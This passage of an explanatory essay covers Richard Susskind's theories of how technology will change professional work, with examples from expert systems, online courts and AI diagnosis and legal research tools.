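# Richard Susskind on automation, innovation and the future of professional work

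## Susskind's career and his account of why professions exist

Richard Susskind is a British author and adviser who has written about law and computers since the 1980s. He is best known for arguing that technology will help professionals such as lawyers, doctors and accountants do their present work faster, and will also give people the results they want from those professions in other ways. He calls the first use of technology automation and the second innovation. He thinks most professionals consider only automation and so underestimate how far demand for their own work could fall. His argument draws on a computer program he helped build in the 1980s and a theory of the professions he published in 2015.

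### Career and main books

Susskind studied law at Glasgow and then wrote a doctorate at Oxford on artificial intelligence and law. He worked on it from 1983 to 1986, as he recalled in a memoir for the Society for Computers and Law, SCL (2013). He studied expert systems, programs that store a human specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and apply them to a user's problem. He then joined the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney to work on expert systems for tax. In 1988 he and the Oxford lawyer Phillip Capper published one for law, the Latent Damage System.

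Interest in AI then faded, and his writing turned to the internet. *The Future of Law* (1996), his fourth book, argued that technology would transform legal practice and the administration of justice. He points out in Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind’s, THE FUTURE OF LAW* that only one person in 25 in the UK was online that year and most lawyers had never seen the Web. In 1998 Lord Bingham, the Lord Chief Justice (the senior judge of England and Wales), appointed him as technology adviser, and he served successive chief justices until 2023. Looking back over those 25 years, the Law Gazette found it odd that AI has only a small part in his 2008 book, *The End of Lawyers?*. Its small part there illustrates that his case against the traditional way of doing professional work never depended on one technology. He was making that case about the Web long before chatbots.

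Generative AI brought him back to his first subject. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he explained that he wrote *How to Think About AI* (2025) for a general audience because he thought technologists were dominating the public debate. The book sets out his three uses of technology: automation, innovation and elimination. Susskind (2026) then returned to his 1996 book, *The Future of Law*. The anniversary edition, which Oxford University Press scheduled for 24 September 2026, reprints the original text unaltered, with a commentary on each chapter and a restatement of his current views. SCL's *The Future of Law* (2026) announced a lecture by him for the same day, subtitled "What if AGI?" He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that, judged by their output, appear as capable as humans at all cognitive tasks.

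### The Latent Damage System

The 1988 program dealt only with how long someone has to sue for negligence when the damage was hidden at first. A building with bad foundations, for example, may show no cracks for years. Parliament had just changed the rules in the Latent Damage Act 1986, whose first section, *Time limits for negligence actions in respect of latent damage*, sets three limits. A claimant has six years from the date the legal right to sue arose, or three years from first knowing the relevant facts if that gives more time. Nobody can sue more than fifteen years after the last negligent act, whatever they knew.

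Write A for the year of accrual, K for the year of knowledge and N for the year of the last negligent act. The deadline is then:

deadline = min( max(A + 6, K + 3), N + 15 )

Suppose an engineer produced a negligent design in 1987, the right to sue arose in 1988, and the owner learned of the damage in 1996. The six-year period ends in 1994 and the three-year period in 1999, so the owner has until 1999 to sue. If the owner had learned of the damage only in 2001, the three-year period would run to 2004, but the fifteen-year limit would bar a claim after 2002.

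Anyone can do that sum once they have the dates, but the dates are hard to establish. The section does not say when a cause of action accrues, so a lawyer has to work that out from decided cases. Knowledge counts only if the damage would have seemed to a reasonable person serious enough to sue over, and it includes anything the claimant could have found out with expert advice that it was reasonable to seek. Capper had written the leading book on this area of law and could work through such questions himself.

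Susskind and Susskind (2017), in *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, a joint lecture by Richard and his son Daniel, describe how the program was made. Richard asked Capper to explain how he solved these problems, and together they turned the explanation into a large decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. They put the tree into Crystal, a ready-made "shell" that could apply whatever rules they supplied. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, noted that the shell offered only propositional logic, a simple logic that joins whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "if". He also noted that most of the rules came from case law, so it is a little misleading to describe the program as one statute in computer form.

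The user answered a series of basic questions, and the program gave the date after which the claim was too late. There were more than two million possible paths through the tree. Twenty-one yes-or-no questions in a row are enough to produce that many (2,097,152), but any human adviser working through them all would occasionally miss one. Susskind, who built the program with Capper, says it cut research time from hours to minutes, and Capper maintained that it was better than he was.

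Butterworths' advertisement for *Latent Damage Law* offered the system as two floppy disks in the back of a hardback, for £64.50. For the price of a textbook, a buyer got software that contained Capper's way of working through the problem and could use it without consulting him. The program therefore already pointed towards legal help without a lawyer present. Susskind said in 2025 that he and others could see in the 1980s that systems might give legal guidance to people who were not experts.

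Susskind was more guarded at the time. In his 1990 article *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, he reported the prevailing view that the proper user was "the lawyer or legally informed person", who should treat the system as an assistant, not a replacement for an expert. He also expected complex work to pass from experts to "less experienced persons". The "non-experts" of his later accounts therefore seem to have been mostly lawyers who did not know this area of law. Expertise still passed to people who lacked it, but the gap in knowledge was much smaller than that between a lawyer and a homeowner.

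The caution also had a technical reason. Bench-Capon observed that a rule-based system eventually reaches a word that its rules do not fully define, and must then rely on the user to decide whether the word applies. His example was a late claim for a welfare benefit, which British law accepted only if the claimant had "good cause". Past cases might establish that a sick claimant could have sent a twelve-year-old to post the form, but not a three-year-old. If the child is six, the program cannot settle the question. Latent damage law poses the same problem because it depends on the word "reasonable". A solicitor can make a decent guess at what a court would consider reasonable, but a layperson might not even understand the question.

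The harshest criticism comes from Philip Leith, a legal scholar in Belfast who had criticised the field since the early 1980s. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) called the whole enterprise a failure. He wrote that supposedly working systems went unused and were little more than checklists, and that worries about liability had deterred developers from selling legal advice programs to the public. He also thought the builders had misunderstood what lawyers know. Barristers he and a colleague interviewed valued their knowledge of procedure, the facts and the particular judge above their knowledge of legal rules. Leith also argued that because each side in litigation argues for its own reading of the law, opposing printouts from two systems would not resolve a dispute.

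Susskind accepts that the systems did not catch on but gives different reasons. The systems were expensive to build, lawyers who charged by the hour had little desire to work faster, and the Web then provided a cheaper way to publish legal guidance. The two explanations are compatible. Leith's argument about what barristers know is strong for a contested trial but much weaker for someone who only wants to find out, before spending any money, whether the deadline for suing has passed.

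### Limited understanding and the grand bargain

In their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*, Richard Susskind and the economist Daniel Susskind asked why society relies on licensed people to provide so much expert knowledge if that knowledge can be useful without the expert present. The book covered eight professions and drew on about a hundred interviews. A paper of the same title (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) gives a shorter version of the argument.

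Earlier theorists had mostly asked what professions do for society, such as maintaining social order, or had listed the features that distinguish a profession from other occupations. The more suspicious quoted George Bernard Shaw, who called professions "conspiracies against the laity". The Susskinds start from the simpler point that nobody can know everything, which they call "limited understanding", a phrase borrowed from the legal philosopher Herbert Hart. People therefore meet problems they cannot solve alone, and they turn to those with "practical expertise", the Susskinds' term for the knowledge, experience and skill that the problem requires. The term is broader than anything in the 1988 decision tree and can include the courtroom know-how that Leith thought the tree left out.

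In a society that stored its knowledge in print and in people's heads, professions were the way to create, maintain and apply practical expertise. Society made what Richard and Daniel Susskind call a grand bargain with them. A profession receives the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and in return it acts as a trusted gatekeeper to its body of knowledge. Nobody signed this bargain, and its terms vary by profession and country. It is a model, like the social contract in political philosophy. Its main implication is that professions are a means to an end. If they exist because people lack expertise, any other way of supplying that expertise should be considered on the same terms.

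The authors think the bargain now serves people badly, and they list four faults. Professions are unaffordable, in that most people and institutions cannot get first-rate professional help, or any. They are antiquated, because they rely on old ways of producing and sharing knowledge when workable alternatives exist. They are opaque, sometimes because the work really is complicated, though the wigs and oak panelling of British courtrooms make the authors suspect that some of the opacity is deliberate. And they underperform, in that the very best expertise is scarce and reaches only a lucky few, which is not a criticism of the ordinary practitioner's competence. This fault is close to the first, because both arise from the limit on how many clients one expert can see. Programs don't have that limit, since an extra copy of a floppy disk costs almost nothing.

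Susskind's theory explains well why people with limited understanding need expertise, but it is less convincing on which new source they should trust. People who cannot solve a problem often cannot tell whether someone else has solved it properly. A professional licence partly makes up for this by showing clients who is qualified and who will answer for bad advice. Susskind saw the difficulty in 1990, when he wrote that no court had yet decided who was liable for losses caused by an expert system. The 2018 paper raises a related worry, that large technology companies might become the new gatekeepers and put up barriers of their own.

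### Six other ways to share expertise

In place of the single traditional route, the Susskinds describe six models for producing and sharing practical expertise:

- Networked experts are still professionals, but they work flexibly through online platforms instead of belonging to one firm or hospital. Doctor on Demand does this in medicine.
- Para-professionals are less expert people whom technology equips for harder tasks, such as a nurse practitioner who uses a diagnostic system to do what once took a doctor.
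- Knowledge engineering turns experts' knowledge into a system for others to use. The Latent Damage System belongs here, and so does much tax-return software.
- Communities of experience let the recipients of a service help one another. On the website PatientsLikeMe, more than 600,000 patients compared symptoms and treatments.
- Embedded knowledge builds the rules into everyday things. A game of solitaire on a phone will not let the player put a red five on a red six, so nobody has to know or enforce the rule.
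- Machine-generated expertise comes from systems that need no human expert. The authors pair no example with this model, but one they describe elsewhere comes close: a program that predicts US Supreme Court decisions from 200 years of case data, as accurately as leading legal scholars.

Only the last does away with human experts altogether, and the authors stress that it is one model of six, although it takes up much of the popular debate. This should give professionals only limited comfort, because in the third, fourth and fifth models too, the person with the problem may never deal with a professional. An expert may have helped to write the tax software, but that expert's work then serves millions of returns. How much paid professional work remains will therefore depend more on how many experts are involved than on whether any are.

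### Jobs, tasks, complements and substitutes

The Susskinds borrow four terms from economics to describe what technology does to work. A task is a single activity, such as reading a contract or examining a patient, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person performs. Technology takes over some tasks, changes others and creates new ones, so a job can alter a great deal before anyone loses it. When *The Economist* reviewed their book, it printed a cartoon, "Professor Dr Robot QC", of a robot wearing a lawyer's wig and a doctor's stethoscope. The Susskinds use it to illustrate the mistake of thinking that a machine takes over a whole job at once.

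A technology complements workers when it makes them better or faster at tasks they still do, and substitutes for them when it performs the tasks in their place. Tax software can do both. An accountant might use it to get through a harder calculation, in which case it is a complement. It was a substitute for the 48 million Americans who in 2014 prepared their returns with online software instead of going to a tax accountant.

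Whether a system complements or substitutes for a professional depends on whose work is being considered. The nurse's diagnostic system complements the nurse and substitutes for the doctor who would otherwise have made the diagnosis. Similarly, the Latent Damage System complemented the solicitor who bought it and substituted for a consultation with Capper.

The fact that a machine has replaced people in a task also does not show how much human work has disappeared. When the Associated Press, the news agency, began using algorithms to write company earnings reports, it soon produced about fifteen times as many as its journalists had alone. Judging by that total, at most one report in fifteen replaced one that a journalist used to write, and the rest were reports the agency had not been producing before.

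## Automation, innovation and elimination: three uses of technology

Susskind defined his three terms briefly in an interview with Bernard Marr (2025), *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It*. They describe what technology does to a service, whereas "complement" and "substitute" describe what it does to a worker. Automation means computerising or streamlining "what we already do today". Innovation means using technology "to allow us to do things that previously weren't possible". Elimination, he told Marr, removes the tasks for which a human service used to exist. He gave the American Arbitration Association a clearer explanation the same month, saying that technology removes the need for the professional service.

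Susskind usually illustrates the three uses with surgery. A robot that does part of the surgeon's work is automation, because the patient still has an operation. A non-invasive therapy is innovation, because it gives the patient the same result without cutting, with less pain and at lower cost. Prevention is elimination, and here Susskind imagines tiny monitoring devices that detect illness before symptoms appear, so that many patients never need the treatment.

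Kidney stone treatment shows how automation, innovation and elimination can coexist. Surgeons used to cut the stones out, and a robot can now help them do it. Since the 1980s, doctors have been able to break up many stones with shock waves from outside the body. Some patients can also take drugs that make new stones less likely to form. A urologist usually supervises the shock-wave treatment, so an innovation in Susskind's sense doesn't necessarily remove the professional.

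In law, a video hearing is automation, because the judge, the lawyers and the order of proceedings stay the same, though nobody has to travel. A court that decides cases without any hearing, from what the parties send in online, is innovation. Elimination is what Susskind calls dispute avoidance, which he compares to putting a fence at the top of a cliff instead of an ambulance at the bottom. A simple example would be software that warns a business it is about to miss a contract deadline. He also talks about "dispute containment", which stops an existing disagreement from escalating. This is only partly elimination, since someone may still have to help settle the dispute.

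### How the terms changed

In Paul Lippe's *Richard Susskind Q&A*, an interview about the 2015 book, Susskind distinguished technologies that "automate" from technologies that "innovate". Meeting a client by video is automation, while online document production is innovation because people get their document without a lawyer's direct involvement. By the time of Ari Kaplan's *Online courts, the future of justice and being bold in 2020*, he called innovation "transformation" and defined it as doing things that weren't previously possible. He used the same word in a *Financial Times* column that year, excerpted by ODR.info, and warned that computerising old court procedures would deliver "mess-for-less".

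By 2025 Susskind had gone back to "innovation", and elimination had become a category of its own. The idea behind elimination was already present in his 2019 book on online courts. Colin Rule's (2020) review of the book, *Richard Susskind, Online Courts and the Future of Justice*, lists dispute avoidance as one of four layers in Susskind's design for a justice system, along with legal health promotion, dispute containment and dispute resolution. Rule, who runs online mediation companies, found the scheme confusing.

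Susskind told Kaplan that he had always drawn the same distinction. The broad contrast has stayed constant, but his test for innovation has changed. In the Lippe interview, document production counts as innovation because it removes the lawyer. In the later definitions, a technology counts if it makes something newly possible. If a law firm uses software to search ten million emails for evidence, far more than any team could have read before the trial, that is innovation by the later test but automation by the earlier one, because the lawyers are all still there. A website that produces simple wills is innovation by the earlier test, because it removes the solicitor, but not by the later one, because people could already make a simple will from a printed form.

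Susskind could reply that the website makes a will possible for someone who could never afford a solicitor, but any large fall in price makes something possible for somebody. If a solicitor used software to cut the price of a will from £300 to £50, that would be automation, and it would still bring in people who had never had a will. His surgical example suggests a more reliable test, which is whether the old process survives. Robotic surgery is still an operation, while non-invasive therapy removes the need for one. By that test, the solicitor's cheaper will is automation and the website is innovation, whoever uses them.

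None of these tests settles how much work a professional will lose. It is tempting to assume that automation complements people and innovation substitutes for them, but all four combinations occur:

| | Complements the worker | Substitutes for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | A robot helps a surgeon to operate | Software checks the claim forms that a court clerk used to check |
| Innovation | A urologist breaks up kidney stones with shock waves | A website produces a contract without a lawyer |

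The clerk's case is an example of what Susskind, following economists, calls task substitution, in which a machine replaces a person and the surrounding process stays the same. He thinks this is a poor guide to what AI will eventually do, though the clerk can still lose a job to it. A completely new process may also need plenty of people to run it, as the online courts discussed below do.

### Outcome-thinking

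The distinction rests on a way of thinking that Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, illustrates with a talk he gave to two thousand neurosurgeons in 2017. He opened by telling them that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons. He later told Marr that there were gasps. He granted that neurosurgeons are the best answer available today for some health problems, but suggested that in fifty years or so people would find it remarkable that anyone used to cut heads open. He wanted those in the room who thought the future lay in robotic neurosurgery to consider the purpose of an operation instead of how a machine could help with it.

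Susskind asks what result people want from each profession. Taxpayers want their financial information to reach the authorities in the right form, and litigants want their disputes resolved "fairly and with finality". He told a group of British generals that citizens want security, not soldiers. If another method delivers the result reliably and is cheaper, better, quicker or more convenient, he expects clients to switch to it. He does not think the profession's own interest is a good reason to stop them. He argues that if scientists developed an affordable vaccine that prevented all cancers, society would phase out oncology, sensitively, and would not ration the vaccine to keep oncologists in work.

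The vaccine is an easy case because it works perfectly and everybody agrees on its purpose. Susskind concedes three limits that matter in less clear-cut cases. Some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, though he struggles to find an example and doesn't accept that courtrooms in general are one. A new process also has to be sustainable, which might mean keeping some of the existing people and procedures to keep it supplied. Finally, clients may want something other than what they need.

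He calls these limits peripheral. For neurosurgery they probably are, since patients don't want surgery for its own sake. In law they are more serious. A system that gives legal guidance draws on decided cases, so people must keep deciding new ones. A tenant who wants a quick settlement may need to hear that her landlord owes her twice what he is offering. The biggest problem is with the word "fairly", because a litigant who wants a fair resolution wants a fair process as part of the outcome. Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people care whether they could tell their side of the story and whether the decision-maker listened, even when they lose.

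### Online courts

Online courts are the best test of all this, because Susskind described them in detail and gave a date for them, and governments have built versions. Rule recounts that Susskind also led a task force of the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, that recommended an internet-based court for low-value civil disputes in England and Wales.

The design he described to Kaplan has two parts. In "online judging", the parties submit their evidence and arguments through a website, and a human judge replies the same way. They don't all have to be present at the same time. A homeowner might upload photographs of a leaking roof on Monday, the roofer might answer on Thursday, and the judge might question them both the following week. Susskind accepts that this may not suit every case. He considers the other part, "extended courts", more controversial. The court would provide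 tools that help people understand their rights and obligations, organise their evidence, formulate their arguments and, if possible, settle before a judge gets involved. People have traditionally needed a lawyer for most of this.

Oral advocacy is Susskind's best example of why a list of things machines can't do gives a professional little protection. Court lawyers often take comfort in thinking that no robot could make a closing speech to a judge, and Susskind agrees that machines are "light years" from it. But when a judge decides from written submissions, the court produces a binding decision without any speeches, so oral advocacy is no longer needed even though no machine has learned to do it.

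Online courts have so far posed only a limited threat to advocates' incomes, because many people with small claims have no lawyer to displace. Susskind told Kaplan that this was partly why lawyers found the book less threatening than his earlier ones. Most of the danger to advocates would come if online courts spread from small claims to large-scale litigation, which he expected to happen once the systems had been shown to work. His firmest forecast, made in 2020, was that online courts would be the dominant way of resolving low-value disputes "and many others" by 2030.

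British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal comes close to his design. It opened in 2016 and handles small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, condominium disputes, some motor accident claims and a few other matters. A user starts with the Solution Explorer, a free tool that asks simple questions and gives legal information based on the answers. In most types of claim, the parties then try to negotiate online. If that fails, a case manager helps them try to reach an agreement, and if that fails too, a tribunal member makes a decision that the courts can enforce. The member usually works from written evidence and arguments, and occasionally holds a hearing by video.

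According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times that year, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved their problem on their own, though others presumably gave up. It received 8,806 claims and closed 6,928, of which 54% ended in agreement or withdrawal and 23% in a final decision. The average dispute took 277 days, up from 150 two years earlier. The tribunal blames rising demand and a budget that pays for too few staff and members.

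According to its monthly figures for mid-2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal received 906 new disputes, closed 848 and had 9,874 still open, five times as many as in March 2022. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost a year even if nobody filed another claim. The Solution Explorer can serve another thousand people at hardly any cost. Online judging has removed the trip to court, but it still relies on scarce experts, because a tribunal member has to read each contested file and write each decision.

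The nearest equivalent in England and Wales is Online Civil Money Claims. HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) opened it nationally in March 2018 for claims of up to £10,000 by people without lawyers, and later let lawyers use it for claims of up to £25,000. HMCTS's *Fact sheet* gives 105,509 claims for 2023, its latest annual figure. The county court's whole caseload is much larger, with 571,250 new claims between April and June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because organisations issue most money claims in bulk and the online service doesn't take bulk claims.

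A bigger problem for Susskind's forecast is that the English service had no online judging in his sense when the government's evaluators examined it. The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025) found that cases moved to paper if they reached the hearing stage, so staff had to duplicate work. Most members of the public were satisfied with the service, but over a third of legal professionals preferred the old ones. In late 2021, about 30% of the claims made on paper or through an older website could probably have gone through the new service. The evaluators found only mixed evidence that the service contributed modestly to access to justice.

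In Susskind's terms, this is mostly automation, with one element of an extended court. People can start, answer and settle a claim online, and the service refers them to mediation unless they opt out, but the hearing itself has not changed. Automation was still worthwhile, because in 2023 it took 9.2 weeks on average to produce a directions order (the judge's or legal adviser's instructions on what the parties must do next), against 29 weeks on paper. HMCTS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) says that more cases now stay online and promises further digitisation of civil justice. In 2025 the justice minister Sarah Sackman told MPs that she wanted using the civil courts to be more like applying for a passport online, the Law Gazette reported. That is outcome-thinking of a sort, although a civil claim, unlike a passport application, involves a defendant.

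Whether the 2030 forecast is on course depends on what counts as resolving a dispute. The Law Gazette also reported that 94% of the county court's judgments in the second quarter of 2026 were default judgments, which a claimant can get when the defendant fails to respond. If undefended claims filed electronically count, the forecast may already be true, but this has little to do with online judging. A fairer test is whether judges decide most contested small claims from online submissions. British Columbia largely passes this test, but England and Wales looks unlikely to do so by 2030 unless the courts change the hearing itself.

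The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer fared worse. It let divorcing couples and quarrelling neighbours work out agreements online and was much admired abroad, but it closed in 2017 because it could not cover its costs. Many Dutch couples wanted a cheap and civil divorce, but too few used the site to get one. Its use was voluntary, whereas British Columbia passed a law that sends small claims to its tribunal. Rechtwijzer is a simple example of Susskind's sustainability limit.

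### Pasquale's objection and unmet legal need

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale thinks Susskind's view of professional work leaves out too much of it. In *Automating the Professions*, for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he complained that the 2015 book reduced the values at stake when human beings resolve disputes to a "utilitarian calculus of speed and efficiency". Much of a professional's job, he argues, is deciding which outcome to aim for. A doctor may have to weigh a longer life against a more bearable one, and a teacher has to choose between helping a disruptive pupil and sending the child out so the others can learn. No single measure of success covers such choices, and society marks their importance by insisting that a human take responsibility for them.

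Pasquale also objects to elimination. He imagines "smart cities" that make many kinds of law-breaking impossible, and traffic cameras that collect fines automatically with no right of appeal. Both would remove a legal problem and the lawyers who deal with it, but also the chance to protest or to argue that the camera was wrong.

Online judging partly answers Pasquale's objection, because a human judge remains responsible for the decision. Susskind had also told Lippe that he didn't want machines to pass life sentences or decide when to switch off life support. By 2025, though, he was asking the American Arbitration Association's listeners to consider whether the state or the market would introduce a way of resolving disputes that relied on AI instead of human judgment. Pasquale's objection applies fully to that proposal.

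Susskind usually replies to critics by asking what people have now. He separates unmet legal need, where people cannot afford any help, from poorly met need, where help exists but is too slow, too costly or out of proportion to the problem. He accepts that the benefits of human and online methods are open to debate when need is poorly met. Where need is unmet, he thinks an AI system is far better than nothing, though he adds that not just any system would be. The group with unmet need is large, and he has cited an OECD figure that only 46% of human beings live under the protection of the law.

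This answer works well for someone who wants to know whether a landlord may keep a deposit, but less well for someone facing an opponent. Pasquale worries about the person who uses an app to sue a large company. If the claim is frivolous, the court may penalise it, and if it is serious, a human defence lawyer will probably outmanoeuvre it. The app can be better than nothing and still be worse than the help the other side has. Pasquale would rather tax the wealthy to pay for poor people's access to human experts, an option that is overlooked when AI is compared only with having no help. That would be expensive, and British Columbia has not found the money to staff even a tribunal that people can use without a lawyer.

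## Technological myopia: judging future systems by today's faults

Susskind accepts that a lawyer who wants a useful tool today is right to worry about its mistakes, but he objects to concluding from them that such tools will never be much use. He calls this error technological myopia, which he defined for the American Arbitration Association in 2025 as judging or predicting the long-term potential of AI "in terms of today's faults and shortcomings".

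He presented the term as one from his new book, but it is about ten years older. In *Legal tech gurus predict imminent changes for lawyers*, Summan attributes the phrase "technological myopia bias" to the 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*. Talking to the NZ Herald about that book, Susskind called it "technical myopia". His example was people who, when he mentioned video conferencing, complained that a call to a grandchild kept dropping. He expected good video calls to be everywhere within ten years, and this happened well before then, during the pandemic.

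Marathe reported in *Beware of "Technological Myopia," Richard Susskind Says About GPT-3.5* that Susskind applied the term to the model behind the first ChatGPT. According to Legal Cheek's *Generative AI won’t disrupt law until late 2020s and beyond, says Susskind*, he thought that AI would not transform legal services within two years, but that most long-term claims "hugely understate its impact".

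### The argument step by step

Susskind's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Present systems make mistakes that limit what people can safely use them for.
2. Companies are putting enormous amounts of money and effort into improving them.
3. That effort will probably overcome most of the mistakes.
4. People making long-term plans should therefore not count on the mistakes continuing.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, so the argument depends on the third. Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that the chances of the market failing to overcome "many of these problems" are minimal. Even if the market overcomes many of them, a single serious fault that remains could be enough to keep a human in the process. Money also does not guarantee success. Governments have funded nuclear fusion research for some seventy years without getting a commercial power station.

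The third step needs to be more likely for some plans than for others. A law student with a forty-year career ahead should prepare for reliable AI even if there is only a 50% chance of it. A court that intends to stop checking an AI system's decisions in 2031 needs to be nearly certain. Susskind makes claims that bear on both kinds of plan. In 2025 he believed that generative AI would be "entirely reliable" by 2030. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes a more modest forecast from the new edition of *The Future of Law*: "reliable for most practical purposes" by the early 2030s. Yet in the same passage Susskind expects most systems to need no human supervision by then, and thinks that a human in the loop would be more likely to make the results worse.

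The obvious alternative is to reason from what technology can do now and will foreseeably do soon. The critics whose paper 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2016) excerpted took this approach, looking about a decade ahead and admitting that their linear analysis might underestimate a radical change. That decade is now over, and ChatGPT arrived less than seven years into it. Its arrival is good evidence for Susskind's warning, but we cannot tell from it which of today's faults will disappear.

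### The AI fallacy and not-us thinking

Susskind describes two other errors that are easy to confuse with technological myopia. One is the AI fallacy, the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. A lawyer who expects computers to improve for another century can still commit this fallacy by insisting that they will never give good advice because they will never think like a lawyer.

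Susskind and Susskind recall that he made this mistake himself in the 1980s, when he and his fellow researchers thought no computer could beat the world chess champion. Their expert systems needed a specialist who could explain his reasoning, as Capper had. A champion like Garry Kasparov could offer a few tips but would otherwise appeal to intuition, which a programmer could not write down. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Nobody had to extract his intuition, because Deep Blue could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player considers about a hundred in a turn.

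Daniel Susskind (2018) argues in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* that labour economists made the same assumption. An influential 2003 paper held that computers could take over only tasks whose rules people can state, which seemed to exclude driving, legal writing and medical diagnosis. When computers began to do such tasks, economists said that machine learning had uncovered rules that people follow but can't put into words. Daniel Susskind thinks this is wrong too. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move on the fifth line from the edge that experts had long considered terrible. It can't have learned that move by uncovering a rule that good players were already following.

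These cases show that a machine doesn't have to copy an expert, but not that every task can be done another way. Chess and Go have fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately. A barrister who advises a client to settle never learns how the trial would have ended.

Not-us thinking is a mistake about whose work will change. While studying eight professions for their 2015 book, the Susskinds noticed that members of each saw far more scope for AI in other professions than in their own. In *How to Think About AI*, a review of Susskind's book of the same name, Cross suggests that a little technical knowledge makes this worse, because someone who has heard that generative AI is just "a glorified text-prediction engine" has an excuse to stop worrying.

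Susskind calls the pattern incoherent. If doctors expect AI to affect lawyers more and lawyers expect the reverse, they can't both be right. But their mistake may be about each other's work rather than their own. A lawyer knows the awkward parts of legal work but sees only the surface of medicine, so the lawyer could be right about law and too optimistic about automating medicine. Susskind admits to a mild form of the pattern himself, because he wrote his 2025 book without AI after feeling that using it would be cheating.

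### Can a machine exercise judgement?

Professionals who think they are exempt from automation usually cite their judgement, and Susskind has given them the same reply for at least ten years. In his interview with Legal Talk Network (2016), he said that judgement solves the problem of uncertainty, since people consult an expert when they don't know all the facts, what the law is or how it applies to them. A machine could therefore solve the same problem by handling uncertainty well, even if nothing it did deserved to be called judgement. Rose reports that in the new edition of *The Future of Law*, he compares the usual objection to asking whether submarines can swim. He says that machines can "manifestly and absolutely" handle uncertainty, because they draw on far more data than one person's experience.

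Medical diagnosis is a fair test of this because a doctor has to decide under uncertainty what is wrong and which test to order next. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

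Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The new study was a fairer contest than Microsoft's first attempt in 2025. In that version, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and got only 19.9% of cases right. In the new study, reference materials raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points, but it was still 47 points below the AI's. Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that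 hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, who took no part. He also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, which fits Susskind's expectation that general investment in AI will remove faults in particular uses.

The simulation left out much of a doctor's work. Every published case has a confirmed diagnosis and a written record from which to answer questions. Real patients forget symptoms, lie about how much they drink, or turn out to have nothing wrong with them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, on research with real patients.

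Even so, the result strongly supports Susskind where the uncertainty is about facts. It supports him less where judgement means choosing what to aim for, as in Pasquale's example of weighing a longer life against a more bearable one, because more data about past patients will not settle which of these a particular patient ought to prefer.

### How reliable are current systems?

Handling uncertainty also means recognising when one doesn't know, and the leading models differ widely in this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of declining. In autumn 2026 the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's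 Gemini 4.

The rate does not measure how often a model is wrong overall. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest. Both give five wrong answers, but the first has a rate of 50% and the second 10%. For a client who cannot check the answers, though, a wrong answer is usually worse than none.

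These figures partly support Susskind, because the 4% shows that frequent guessing is avoidable. But they are also evidence against relying on investment alone, because OpenAI has spent as heavily as almost anyone and its model still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer.

Evaluations of legal research tools have had mixed results. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to lawyers. The tools gave false information or cited a source that did not support their claims between 17% and 33% of the time. In October 2025 the testing firm Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal products with human lawyers. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. That comparison did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so the results don't show whether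 their tools had improved.

Courts keep finding citations to cases that don't exist. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited were invented. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Such incidents show how much harm an unchecked error can do, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which AI got the citations right.

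### When the trend line was wrong

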